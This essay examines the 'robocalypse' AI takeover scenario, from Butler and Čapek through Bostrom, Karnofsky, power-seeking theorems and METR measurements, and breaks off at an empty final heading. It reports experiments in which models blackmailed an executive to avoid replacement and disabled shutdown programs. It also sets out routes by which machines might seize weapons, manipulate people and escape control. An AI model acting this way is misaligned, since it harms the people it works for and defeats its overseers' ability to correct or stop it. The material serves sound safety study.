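# The "robocalypse" scenario: could better-designed machines take over human weapons and decisions?

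## What is the "robocalypse" scenario?

The robocalypse, short for "robotic apocalypse", is a scenario in which better-designed machines turn on people, defeat or disable human weapons, and take over human decision-making. Most people know it from films, above all the *Terminator* series, in which a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors with an army of robots. The idea that machines might displace their makers is much older than the computer. Since the mid-twentieth century, mathematicians, engineers and scholars of war have asked how much of the scenario could come true.

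The word has other uses. *Robocalypse* is a 2008 strategy game for the Nintendo DS in which the player commands one robot army against another. Daniel H. Wilson's similarly titled novel *Robopocalypse* (2011) is about an AI named Archos that makes cars, aircraft and household robots attack the people around them. Economists use the word for mass job loss rather than violence. Autor and Salomons (2017), in *Robocalypse Now*, applied it to a future in which technology takes over so many tasks that it impoverishes people who live by their labour. They found, in data from 19 developed countries ending in 2007, that industries tended to shed workers as they grew more productive, while total employment in a country generally rose.

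### The argument in three steps

Without its plot, the scenario is a short argument:

1. Machines become better designed than people and than the weapons people use.
2. Therefore human weapons fail against the machines.
3. Therefore the machines take over the decisions that people now make.

Neither "therefore" holds as it stands.

A machine can be better than people at many things and still be no harder to blow up, so better design alone doesn't make human weapons fail. A chess program that no human can beat still runs on a computer that anyone can unplug. The machines would have to be better at what decides fights: finding the enemy, hitting it, surviving its fire and replacing what it destroys. Numbers matter too, since a few excellent machines may lose to many mediocre ones. People would presumably also have their own machines to use against the rebels, perhaps of the same design. Apart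 from fighting power, the scenario requires that the machines have some reason to oppose people, and that people fail to stop them while stopping them is still easy.

The failure of human weapons would not by itself put machines in charge. Many human conquerors have won wars and then struggled to govern. To set budgets or allot food, machines that had destroyed every army on earth would still need aims that ruling serves, the ability to run what they had seized, and either people who obeyed them or enough machines to do without people.

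The conclusion can also come true even if the middle step is false. If governments and companies hand their decisions to machines because machines decide faster or more cheaply, machines gain control even though human weapons still work. A good argument against robot armies therefore doesn't rule out machine rule. Evidence that people are delegating decisions also isn't evidence that an attack is coming.

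### Basic terms

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on other systems. One example is a program that, when told to cut a firm's computing bill, reads the accounts, logs in to the servers and shuts some of them down. A program that translates a sentence on request is not an agent.

An agent is misaligned if its aims differ from those its developers or users intended. It need not be malicious. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an example in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), long before the term existed. If a bottle factory is programmed to maximize productivity, its owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

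Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in almost every intellectual field. Both terms describe only intellectual ability, but "superior design" might mean a cleverer program, a tougher robot, or both. Arguments for the scenario often shift between these meanings.

Loss of control, the broadest of these ideas, means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. An AI takeover is a form of loss of control in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against people's will, by force or otherwise. The robocalypse is a takeover that happens through fighting. A self-copying AI program that nobody could eradicate would be a loss of control, but not necessarily a takeover.

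### From Butler to Warwick

In June 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, sent *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the pseudonym "Cellarius". He argued that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had, and that usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shapes living things. He believed people were making their own successors by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves.

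Butler expected machines to keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, without any rebellion. They would treat people well because they would still need someone to feed them, mend them and build the next generation. That dependence would last until machines could reproduce on their own, a prospect he thought remote and joked about as a courtship between steam engines. The only war in the letter is the "war to the death" that he urges people to begin at once against every machine. If anyone replied that this was impossible, he added, the reply would prove that human servitude had already begun. His tone is playful, but his point still holds. People who cannot live without their machines have lost the option of destroying them, whatever weapons they have.

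Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* introduced the word "robot" and depicted a robot uprising. Its Robots are artificial workers made from synthetic organic matter. When American workmen smash the Robots, other people give the Robots firearms to use against them. Governments then turn Robots into soldiers, and wars multiply. When human births stop, universities petition for limits on Robot production, but the shareholders refuse and the governments want more Robots for their armies. A Robot named Radius, whom a scientist has given a better brain than the rest, announces that he wants to be "master over people", who are weaker and less skilful than Robots and only give orders.

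The revolt that follows kills almost everyone, and nearly ends the Robots too, because the secret of making them is lost. Čapek gives the Robots a motive in Radius's pride, but humans had ordered and paid for the Robots' military strength.

In 1951, Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as Butler had described in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). The inhabitants of Erewhon ban machinery to prevent this. Turing's remark is about who ends up in control and doesn't mention a battle.

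Wiener also had Butler in mind. He rejected the view that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, citing draughts-playing programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He worried that a machine may finish its task before anyone understands what it is doing, so that human criticism, though possible in theory, comes too late. If people cannot step in, he argued, they need to be sure that the purpose they gave the machine is the one they really want.

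Wiener also used slavery to illustrate the problem with obedience. A master wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. These problems could arise even if the machine were not hostile. He still expected the brain to do better than machines at some level of reasoning for a long time, even if that level kept rising.

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, was the writer who came closest to the three-step argument. "Before long our reign will come to an end," he wrote in *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997), a newspaper article from the week his book *March of the Machines* (1997) appeared. The publisher's description of the book raised the prospect of robots as intelligent as humans in ten years and the possibility that they would treat people as people treat animals. It also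 reported his call for an anti-proliferation treaty. Warwick put the reasoning most plainly in an interview with Roy Christopher, published as *Kevin Warwick*. He said people dominate the earth through intelligence "coupled with the power to do something about it", so anything with more of both will most likely be in control.

The ten years ended in 2007 without such robots. The date was wrong, but that doesn't refute the inference. The inference relies too heavily on the word "power". If a machine is more powerful than humanity, its dominance hardly needs an argument. But Warwick assumes this power in his formula without explaining how a more intelligent machine would get it.

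### Singer's conditions for a machine takeover

The magazine *Slate* asked Peter W. Singer, an American scholar of warfare who had just written a book on military robots, whether the machine revolt in *Terminator* could ever happen. The American armed forces by then had more than 7,000 drones and more than 12,000 ground robots. In *Gaming the Robot Revolution*, Singer (2009) set out four conditions that machines would have to meet before they could take over the world.

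The machines would need a survival instinct or a will to power. Skynet attacks because its frightened operators try to switch it off. Singer answered that armies buy robots so they can lose them instead of soldiers, and that building in a survival instinct would defeat that purpose. One officer told him that when a robot dies, nobody has to write a letter to its mother. This is a good reply about what designers want, but it does not cover aims that nobody designed. A machine might resist being switched off simply because it could not then finish its task. Experiments are needed to find out whether real systems behave that way.

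The machines would also have to be more intelligent than humans while lacking good human qualities such as empathy or ethics. Singer thought computers might eventually become that intelligent, but he considered it far from certain, citing his robot vacuum cleaner, which could not work out how to get out from under the sofa. He also mentioned "social robotics", a field that tries to give machines the human qualities that would prevent this scenario. But a vacuum cleaner from 2009 doesn't show what AI can do in 2026. The intelligence condition may also be too strict, since the machines Wiener described can do great damage without being more intelligent than people in general.

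Singer's third requirement was that robots be able to fuel, repair and reproduce themselves without human help, which he called far beyond anything in existence. The Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, could take off alone, fly 3,000 miles, stay up for 24 hours and land itself, but people on the ground had to refuel it, replace its broken parts and update its instructions. Butler made the same point about dependence using steam engines.

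Finally, people would have to have no useful fail-safe, meaning no way to override, halt or disable the machines. Singer's argument that this would not happen rested mostly on hope. He expected a generation raised on *Terminator* to see the need for an off switch, and thought that if they didn't, the robots' software would probably crash at the decisive moment. He sounded less confident in an interview that became Gizmodo's *Why the Terminator Uprising (Probably) Won't Ever Happen*, where he pointed out that an army does not want a robot that Osama bin Laden can turn off by reaching round the back. A switch that is easy for the owner to use may also be easy for the enemy to use, so weapon designers have a reason to make it harder to reach.

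Gizmodo's list leaves out intelligence without empathy and adds surprise, meaning that the robots must gain their advantages before people notice. Singer thought this unlikely at first, because semi-superintelligent robots would have to come before superintelligent ones, and somebody would push back at each stage. But he also thought progress might speed up so much that the last stages went by "too quickly for people to see". How much the early stages protect people depends on whether anyone recognises them as warnings and can act in time.

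Singer raised the main objection to his own list, which is that a superintelligent machine would find a way around each barrier. Skynet, for example, manipulates and blackmails people into doing what it needs, and it rewrites its own software. The objection is strong against the need for robot mechanics and against fail-safes, because a machine that can deceive, pay or threaten people can get them to pour the fuel and leave the off switch alone. It is much weaker against the other conditions. A machine with no will to power, for instance, has no reason to acquire one. Singer answered that self-modifying software might develop in any direction, just as humanity produced both Gandhi and Hitler, but that doesn't make a bad motive likely. The objection also assumes that a superintelligence already exists, so it doesn't explain how one could develop unnoticed.

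But he ended by suggesting that *The Matrix* is a better guide than *Terminator*, because people already live inside a web of technology that few of them understand and that increasingly shapes how they work, communicate and fight. He asked why machines would need to plot a takeover when people could already do nothing important without them. Butler ended with a similar argument in 1863. It moves a little too quickly from dependence to loss of control, since people also depend on water pumps, which make no decisions. People lose control when the thing they depend on makes choices they can no longer correct or stop, which can happen gradually and without any attack.

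### Four ways human weapons could fail

Singer's conditions describe the machines but are vague about the weapons. The claim that human weapons would be useless can mean four different things, and each requires something different of the machines.

The machines could outfight humans. This is the version shown in films, and Warwick's talk of superior strength also suggests it. It is the most physically demanding version, because the machines would need large numbers of robots, supported by fuel, spare parts and factories, while humans attacked all of these.

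Alternatively, the machines could turn people's own weapons against them. They might break into the networks that carry orders, or take control of robots that armies already use. In Čapek's play, the weapons themselves change sides. In this scenario, the machines don't need better weapons than people have, and every improvement in human weapons gives them more to capture. But they can only take over weapons that contain or obey a computer, which rules out an ordinary rifle.

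Even if the weapons worked perfectly, they might have no usable target. An AI system is software that could run as many copies in several countries, on computers that in some cases also serve banks and hospitals. A missile can destroy a data centre, but somebody has to know which one to hit, be willing to hit it, and have reason to think that no copy survives elsewhere. Butler's difficulty also applies, because people may hold back from destroying machines that keep them alive.

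Alternatively, people may already have handed machines the decision to use the weapons. The clearest case is an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Machines can also take over commanders' choice between war and peace. Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day program the pushing of the button in a nuclear war. He observed that nobody could train such a machine on real experience, because enough nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. Its designers would have to use war games instead. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might well choose a policy that won on points but destroyed the nation. This would not require the machine to rebel, because its owners would have given it control of the weapons.

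## How capable would the machines have to be?

Writers who think machines could defeat humanity outright disagree about how capable the machines would have to be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a single superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks machines about as capable as people could do it if there were enough of them. A more modest view is that machines would only need to be better than people at war.

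### One superintelligence

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compared humanity's future position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas themselves. His argument relies on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to overcome all opposition. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading guide to the book, describes his test as advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". Because the advantage is relative, the same machine might have it in a world without other advanced AI but lack it in a world with a dozen equally capable rivals.

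The guide's next instalment, *Superintelligence 8*, lists six abilities that Bostrom thinks would matter most to a machine seeking control. He calls them superpowers, but only when they substantially exceed the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. Skill at improving its own intelligence would help the machine acquire the other five. Strategic skill would help it reach distant goals despite opposition, and social manipulation would win it supporters and help it escape its makers' control. It could steal computers, money and infrastructure by hacking, or earn money through economic productivity. Technology research would give it military force and surveillance. Only research produces new weapons directly, but the other abilities supply the people, money and computers needed to build them. The machine could therefore begin with one strong skill and acquire the rest.

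In Bostrom's story, researchers build a system that helps to improve itself. It gets better at this until it does most of the work, and its ability then increases rapidly in an "intelligence explosion". The machine makes a long-term plan, behaves well while it prepares, and then acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset.

One machine could get far ahead of all others if AI improved fast enough. Leading technology projects have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If AI systems double in ability every year, a project six months behind has about 70% of the leader's ability. If they double every week, the leader is about 67 million times as capable, because six months contain 26 doublings. These rates are only illustrations, but they show why the argument depends on a very fast intelligence explosion.

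Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, doubted that any such gap would open. In a guest contribution to Grace's post, he argued that new technologies usually spread because their owners gain more by selling them than by hoarding them. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, and that even a 1,000-fold jump would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. A commenter replied that the machine need not outproduce the world if it could steal, or if it could overpower a well-chosen part of it, such as the main armies. Christiano answered that the rest of the world is good at using force too, and that a suddenly rich firm is more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with stealing everyone else's.

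Under the same post, readers argued over the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated millions. Disease and large numbers of local allies explain much of the Spanish victory, so it is poor evidence of what superior weapons can achieve. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, commented that a machine could find allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions.

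### Many machines of human ability

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky argued that machines would not need superintelligence to defeat humanity. He left aside why they would attack, and imagined an AI system that can do whatever a person can do working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first one would already have enough to run a great many copies.

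The number follows from a simple division:

copies for one year = training compute ÷ (compute per second to run one copy × seconds in a year)

Engineers count compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy would take 10^14 FLOP per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the compute used for training could run about 320 million copies for a year. He puts several hundred million at more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

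Both inputs are assumptions. Karnofsky took them from the "biological anchors" framework of the researcher Ajeya Cotra, but he assumes that running a model takes about a tenth of the compute in her central estimate. His training compute is about ten times her central estimate of what would be available in 2036. The table shows how the result changes with the inputs. The lowest training figure, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is an assumption closer to the largest training runs of 2025.

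| Assumed training compute (FLOP) | Assumed compute to run one copy (FLOP per second) | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 10^14 | 320 million |
| 10^30 | 10^15 | 32 million |
| 10^29 | 10^15 | 3.2 million |
| 5 × 10^26 | 10^14 | 160,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 10^15 | 16,000 |

A workforce of 160,000 is the size of a large company's, and nobody expects a large company to defeat the world. But Karnofsky's inputs assume such AI arrives early, and he notes that Cotra's central assumptions would produce more copies. The formula also limits the compute for running copies to the amount used in training. A company that trained its system in four months and kept the same computers running all year could run three times as many copies.

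He also treats the first population as a starting point, since the copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one. That is a reasonable reply to the low figures in the table, but it makes his argument more like Bostrom's, because it depends on rapid growth as well as a large initial number.

The copies must also act together. Critics object that AI controlled by many different people would create a balance of power. Karnofsky answers that if the AIs are willing to coordinate, only the totals matter, with AIs on one side and people on the other. Grace observes that all the copies of an AI could together far exceed humanity's abilities and still have no strategic advantage, because they work for different owners. The division gives the size of the workforce, but the copies would act as one force only if they shared an aim, which Karnofsky assumes here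 and leaves for later posts to defend.

### Better only at war

A machine might also be dangerous if it were superhuman at fighting and unremarkable at everything else, as a reader suggests in a comment under *Superintelligence 8*. If such a narrow war-planner worked inside a national military, people might be unable to stop it before it did enormous damage, even if they might hope to outwit it.

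The literature on rivalry between states gives the clearest picture of what such superiority might consist of. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists capabilities that proponents expect from advanced AI. They include coordinated drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, and systems that make battlefield information untrustworthy. The list does not show that machines would have such advantages over human forces.

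This is the lowest of the three bars, but clearing it doesn't produce a robocalypse. If a brilliant war-planning machine wins, its owner is likely to benefit. Amadori and colleagues call the belief in such a victory the "dominance doctrine", and its adherents expect the winning state to keep its AI under control. To take charge itself, the machine would have to escape its owner's control and keep itself supplied, which takes some of the strategic and social skill that the narrow version leaves out.

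### Is intelligence the same as power?

All three accounts assume that some kind of ability leads to control. In a review of Bostrom's book quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that the larger growth in brains before humans appeared had brought no comparable gain in power. He wrote that a supercomputer might be to people what a person is to a mouse, but it might also be what an elephant is to a mouse. AI Impacts' *Will malign AI agents control the future?* (2023) similarly argues that the more intelligent animals aren't generally the dominant ones. It adds that people don't usually lose power by owning software far better than they are at something.

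A comment under *Superintelligence 8* suggests a good reply. If people became powerful by storing and passing on knowledge rather than through individual intelligence, then doing both better should bring more power, and AI may well do both better.

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the objection further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and they attribute humanity's power to its tools and accumulated knowledge, because human brains have changed little since ancient times. On their view, real-world experiments and institutions determine how quickly any technology takes effect. A drug trial, for example, can't finish before the patients have had time to get better or worse, however clever its designer.

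One reply is that these limits mostly constrain people who respect them. A hostile machine would not wait for a regulator's approval, and careful institutions don't slow down careless ones. In July 2025, for example, xAI updated its chatbot Grok, which then publicly called itself "MechaHitler". xAI briefly took it offline and then restored it, and people kept asking it questions. A machine without institutions of its own could also pay or deceive people who work in them.

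The replies don't remove the physical limits. New weapons need testing, and factories take time to build, whoever is in charge. The objection is therefore strongest against a sudden conquest with novel weapons, and weaker against attacks made entirely through software or against machines that can spend years accumulating resources.

### Would self-improvement run away?

Bostrom's intelligence explosion also requires each improvement to make the next one easier. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that research usually gets harder, because people find the easy ideas first. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip for decades, but doing so came to require about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

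The disagreement is about how much harder research becomes as AI systems improve. Suppose that each doubling of a system's ability also doubles the speed of research, and that each doubling takes *k* times as much research as the one before. Each doubling then takes *k*/2 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months and *k* is 1.5, the next takes 9 months and the one after that less than 7. Without an outside limit, ability would grow without bound within 48 months. If *k* is 3, the first three doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows even though machines are doing the research.

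Believers in an intelligence explosion reply that chips kept improving because companies hired more researchers, and that AI would supply millions more. Thorstad answers that a shortage of any one input can hold up the rest. If a million artificial researchers are waiting for chips, electricity or experimental results, they work no faster than a few hundred would.

The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.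 Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI. METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, although Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that it had little confidence in that conclusion.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), takes this as a sign that, if the trend simply continues, AI systems may be less than a year from improving themselves without people. METR is more measured in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

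A doubled pace is a large effect, but it isn't yet self-sustaining. Anthropic's researchers used AI mainly as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A single speed-up also fits more than one value of *k*. It could be the start of an explosion or a one-time gain, like the one researchers got from their first computers.

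The estimate is shaky. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Employees using the newest internal model put their speed-up at around 12 times, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

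### What the capability measures leave out

METR also publishes the best-known measure of general capability, the time horizon. Its staff give AI agents tasks that human experts have completed, and estimate how long a task would take a human expert if an agent has a 50% chance of completing it. The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and agents usually finish them much faster than people. In its January update, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023.

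The best systems have since exceeded the range that the test can measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Values near 16 hours may also be too high. In a March analysis of its own assumptions, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for errors in task lengths might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out anything from no cut to 60%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

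On 20 November 2026 METR published a new assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which used longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models are still improving exponentially in some capabilities but lag behind on work that needs judgement. In one test, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

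Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that benchmarks exaggerate even the progress in research. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google that show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. He has little comparable data from Anthropic, so his evidence doesn't directly contradict METR's findings there.

Even a perfect measure of time horizon would be a poor guide to a machine's ability to fight. The tasks behind the established measure come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and only cybersecurity has an obvious military use. Ability varies widely between fields. In a METR (2026) note on the measure's limits, one of its main developers put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Claude Opus 4.5, from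 the same company as Sonnet, had a horizon of nearly five hours on METR's usual tasks.

The tasks are also self-contained, with clear criteria for success. They don't require an agent to keep a fleet supplied for months while an enemy adapts to its tactics. A horizon measured at 50% reliability is a low standard for war. A plan with ten steps that must all work, each with an independent 50% chance, succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step, it still fails about nine times in ten, and a failed attack warns the defenders.

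## Would machines have a reason to turn on people?

Machines that could win a war would still need a reason to start one, but the scenario doesn't depend on them feeling pride, resentment of their owners or fear of death. Fiction tends to give robots these human motives. Čapek's Radius, for example, is proud.

Hatred is the least likely motive, because few people have a reason to build it into a machine and it helps with hardly any task. A built-in survival instinct is a little more plausible, but machines have not gone through the natural selection that gave animals theirs, and Singer pointed out that armies want expendable robots.

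Conflict could also be a by-product of some other goal. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep a factory running all night, and an engineer wants to stop the line for repairs. If the instruction didn't mention repairs, the agent might lock the engineer out of the control system, even if it had no feelings about the engineer.

If ordinary goals can set machines against people, the robocalypse could happen even if machines can't hate. Otherwise, somebody would have to make the machines hostile on purpose, and the danger would come from that person.

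### From an ordinary goal to a conflict

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the argument its modern form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He claimed that without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and gather resources regardless of anyone's safety. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that appears unless designers counteract it. Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence*, listing five instrumental goals, which an agent seeks because they help it achieve other goals: surviving, keeping its present aims, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and gaining more resources.

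The argument runs as follows:

1. A capable agent pursues its goal by planning, which means comparing the likely results of different actions.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the agent keeps running, keeps the same goal and has more resources.
3. A capable agent will notice this and seek those things, unless its goal or its design gives it a reason not to.
4. People can switch the agent off, change its goal and use the same resources themselves.
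5. The agent therefore has a reason to resist people or take control away from them.

Omohundro's chess robot stops winning chess games if its owner shuts it down or retrains it to play draughts. Extra computers let it search further ahead. The owner controls the switch, the software and the computers, so the robot could win more games by taking control of all three.

The third step is the most doubtful. A reason to resist may be weaker than the agent's reasons to comply, especially if its designers have made obedience part of its goal. Some goals are also too limited to justify much effort, so a robot that only has to win one game by noon gains little from a second data centre. And an agent that is weaker than the people around it will usually do better by cooperating, which is why the machine in Bostrom's scenario behaves well until it is strong.

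### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. Each action leads to new states with fixed probabilities, and a reward function assigns each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time.

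They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

power of *s* = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in that state. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

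Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck forever in one state, such as "off", has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. An agent with more options therefore has more power, regardless of which rewards it is given.

The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose an agent can end up in any of four states, one of which is "off", and cares only about its long-run average reward. If any four rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, the highest falls on "off" in only a quarter of the shuffles, so the optimal agent avoids shutdown in the other three-quarters. For such cases, the original theorem guarantees that the agent avoids shutdown in at least half of the shuffles, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers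 Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this to three-quarters for a small example of this kind. The share grows with the number of states that the agent can reach only by staying on. The later paper suggests that perhaps one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

In the theorem, "most reward functions" refers to a count of shuffled rewards, not to most of the goals that developers would actually give a machine. Developers choose and train for particular behaviour, and they may manage to pick one of the exceptions. The theorem also describes perfect decision-makers. Turner and colleagues left the step from optimal policies to learned ones to future work and made no claim about when AI might seek power on a large scale. The 2022 paper extends the result to some imperfect agents, provided that changing their goals easily changes what they do.

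The theorem also identifies which action is best, but not how much better it is. If rewards are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the best of ten options is worth 10/11 on average and the best of a hundred is worth 100/101. An agent that already has many ways to do well gains little from more, so even a small risk of failure could make a grab for power a bad choice. "Power" in the model also includes staying switched on, so the four-state agent counts as seeking power when it avoids shutdown, even though its world contains no people.

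### Three objections

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador reject the link between intelligence and a wish to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), they argued that humans evolved both, whereas AI never had to compete for survival and so has no such impulse. This is a good answer to Warwick, who assumed that the more intelligent party would rule, but it doesn't apply to the five-step argument, which doesn't depend on an impulse to dominate.

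Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made that reply in an online debate with LeCun the same year. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If a person might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person, the optimal plan is to press the button. LeCun answered that survival no longer serves the robot's objective once it has delivered the coffee, and that only a very foolish engineer would build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. By then the two disagreed mainly about whether engineers can reliably put in those safeguards, and no longer about instinct.

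The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputes the second step. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he asked what rational agents would do if their desires were random. He found that they would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, and keep more options open later. He found no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as survival and resources. An agent with random desires may prefer an outcome in which it no longer exists. Gallow concluded that instrumental reasoning gives at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

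The best reply is that developers train agents to finish long and difficult tasks, rather than giving them random goals. Computers, money and access to other systems help with most of those tasks, so real goals may favour gaining resources more than random ones do. But this reply makes the argument much less general, because it now depends on what developers train for.

Christian Tarsney, also a philosopher, accepts that step in part but doubts that it predicts much. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he argued that we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goal. A laboratory is worth more to an agent that wants to cure a disease, and a television station to one that wants to win an election. He made an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would serve almost any goal.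 Defenders of the argument can accept this, since they worry most about such agents. But the argument is then least informative about machines that are nowhere near that position, including today's.

### Models facing replacement or shutdown

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested whether 16 current models from several developers would behave as the argument predicts in simulated companies. In the best-known test, a model managing a firm's email learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. The firm's new strategy also conflicted with the model's assigned goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models still blackmailed him when the researchers removed the goal conflict and left only the planned replacement.

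Anthropic itself pointed out that the test was artificial. The researchers had planted the affair in the inbox and removed most of the harmless options, and the company knew of no such behaviour in real use. The models may also have treated the test as a story and continued it in the expected way. However, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was a test. This counts against the idea that it was only continuing a story, though a model's comments on its situation are weak evidence of how it came to act as it did.

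Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, tested shutdown more directly in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025). The researchers gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. The models could edit the program that carried out the shutdown. In more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, some models disabled it to finish the problems. Even when the instructions told them to allow the shutdown, one model sabotaged it in 97% of trials with one wording of the instructions. Other models almost never resisted.

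Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, offered a simpler explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had received conflicting orders to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. When the researchers stated that accepting the shutdown came first, resistance disappeared in the models they tested. Palisade's larger set of trials also showed that wording had a large effect. These results are reassuring about survival instincts, but less so about the risk that models will resist shutdown as a by-product of pursuing a task. Real instructions are often ambiguous, and a model that disables a shutdown program to finish its sums is doing what Omohundro expected.

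Summerfield and colleagues, mostly at Britain's AI Security Institute, made a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on scheming AI to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes, lacked proper controls and read human motives into what they saw. The criticism fits the blackmail test, where one vivid story attracted most of the attention. It applies less to Palisade, which varied its instructions and ran many trials.

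### The Hugging Face incident

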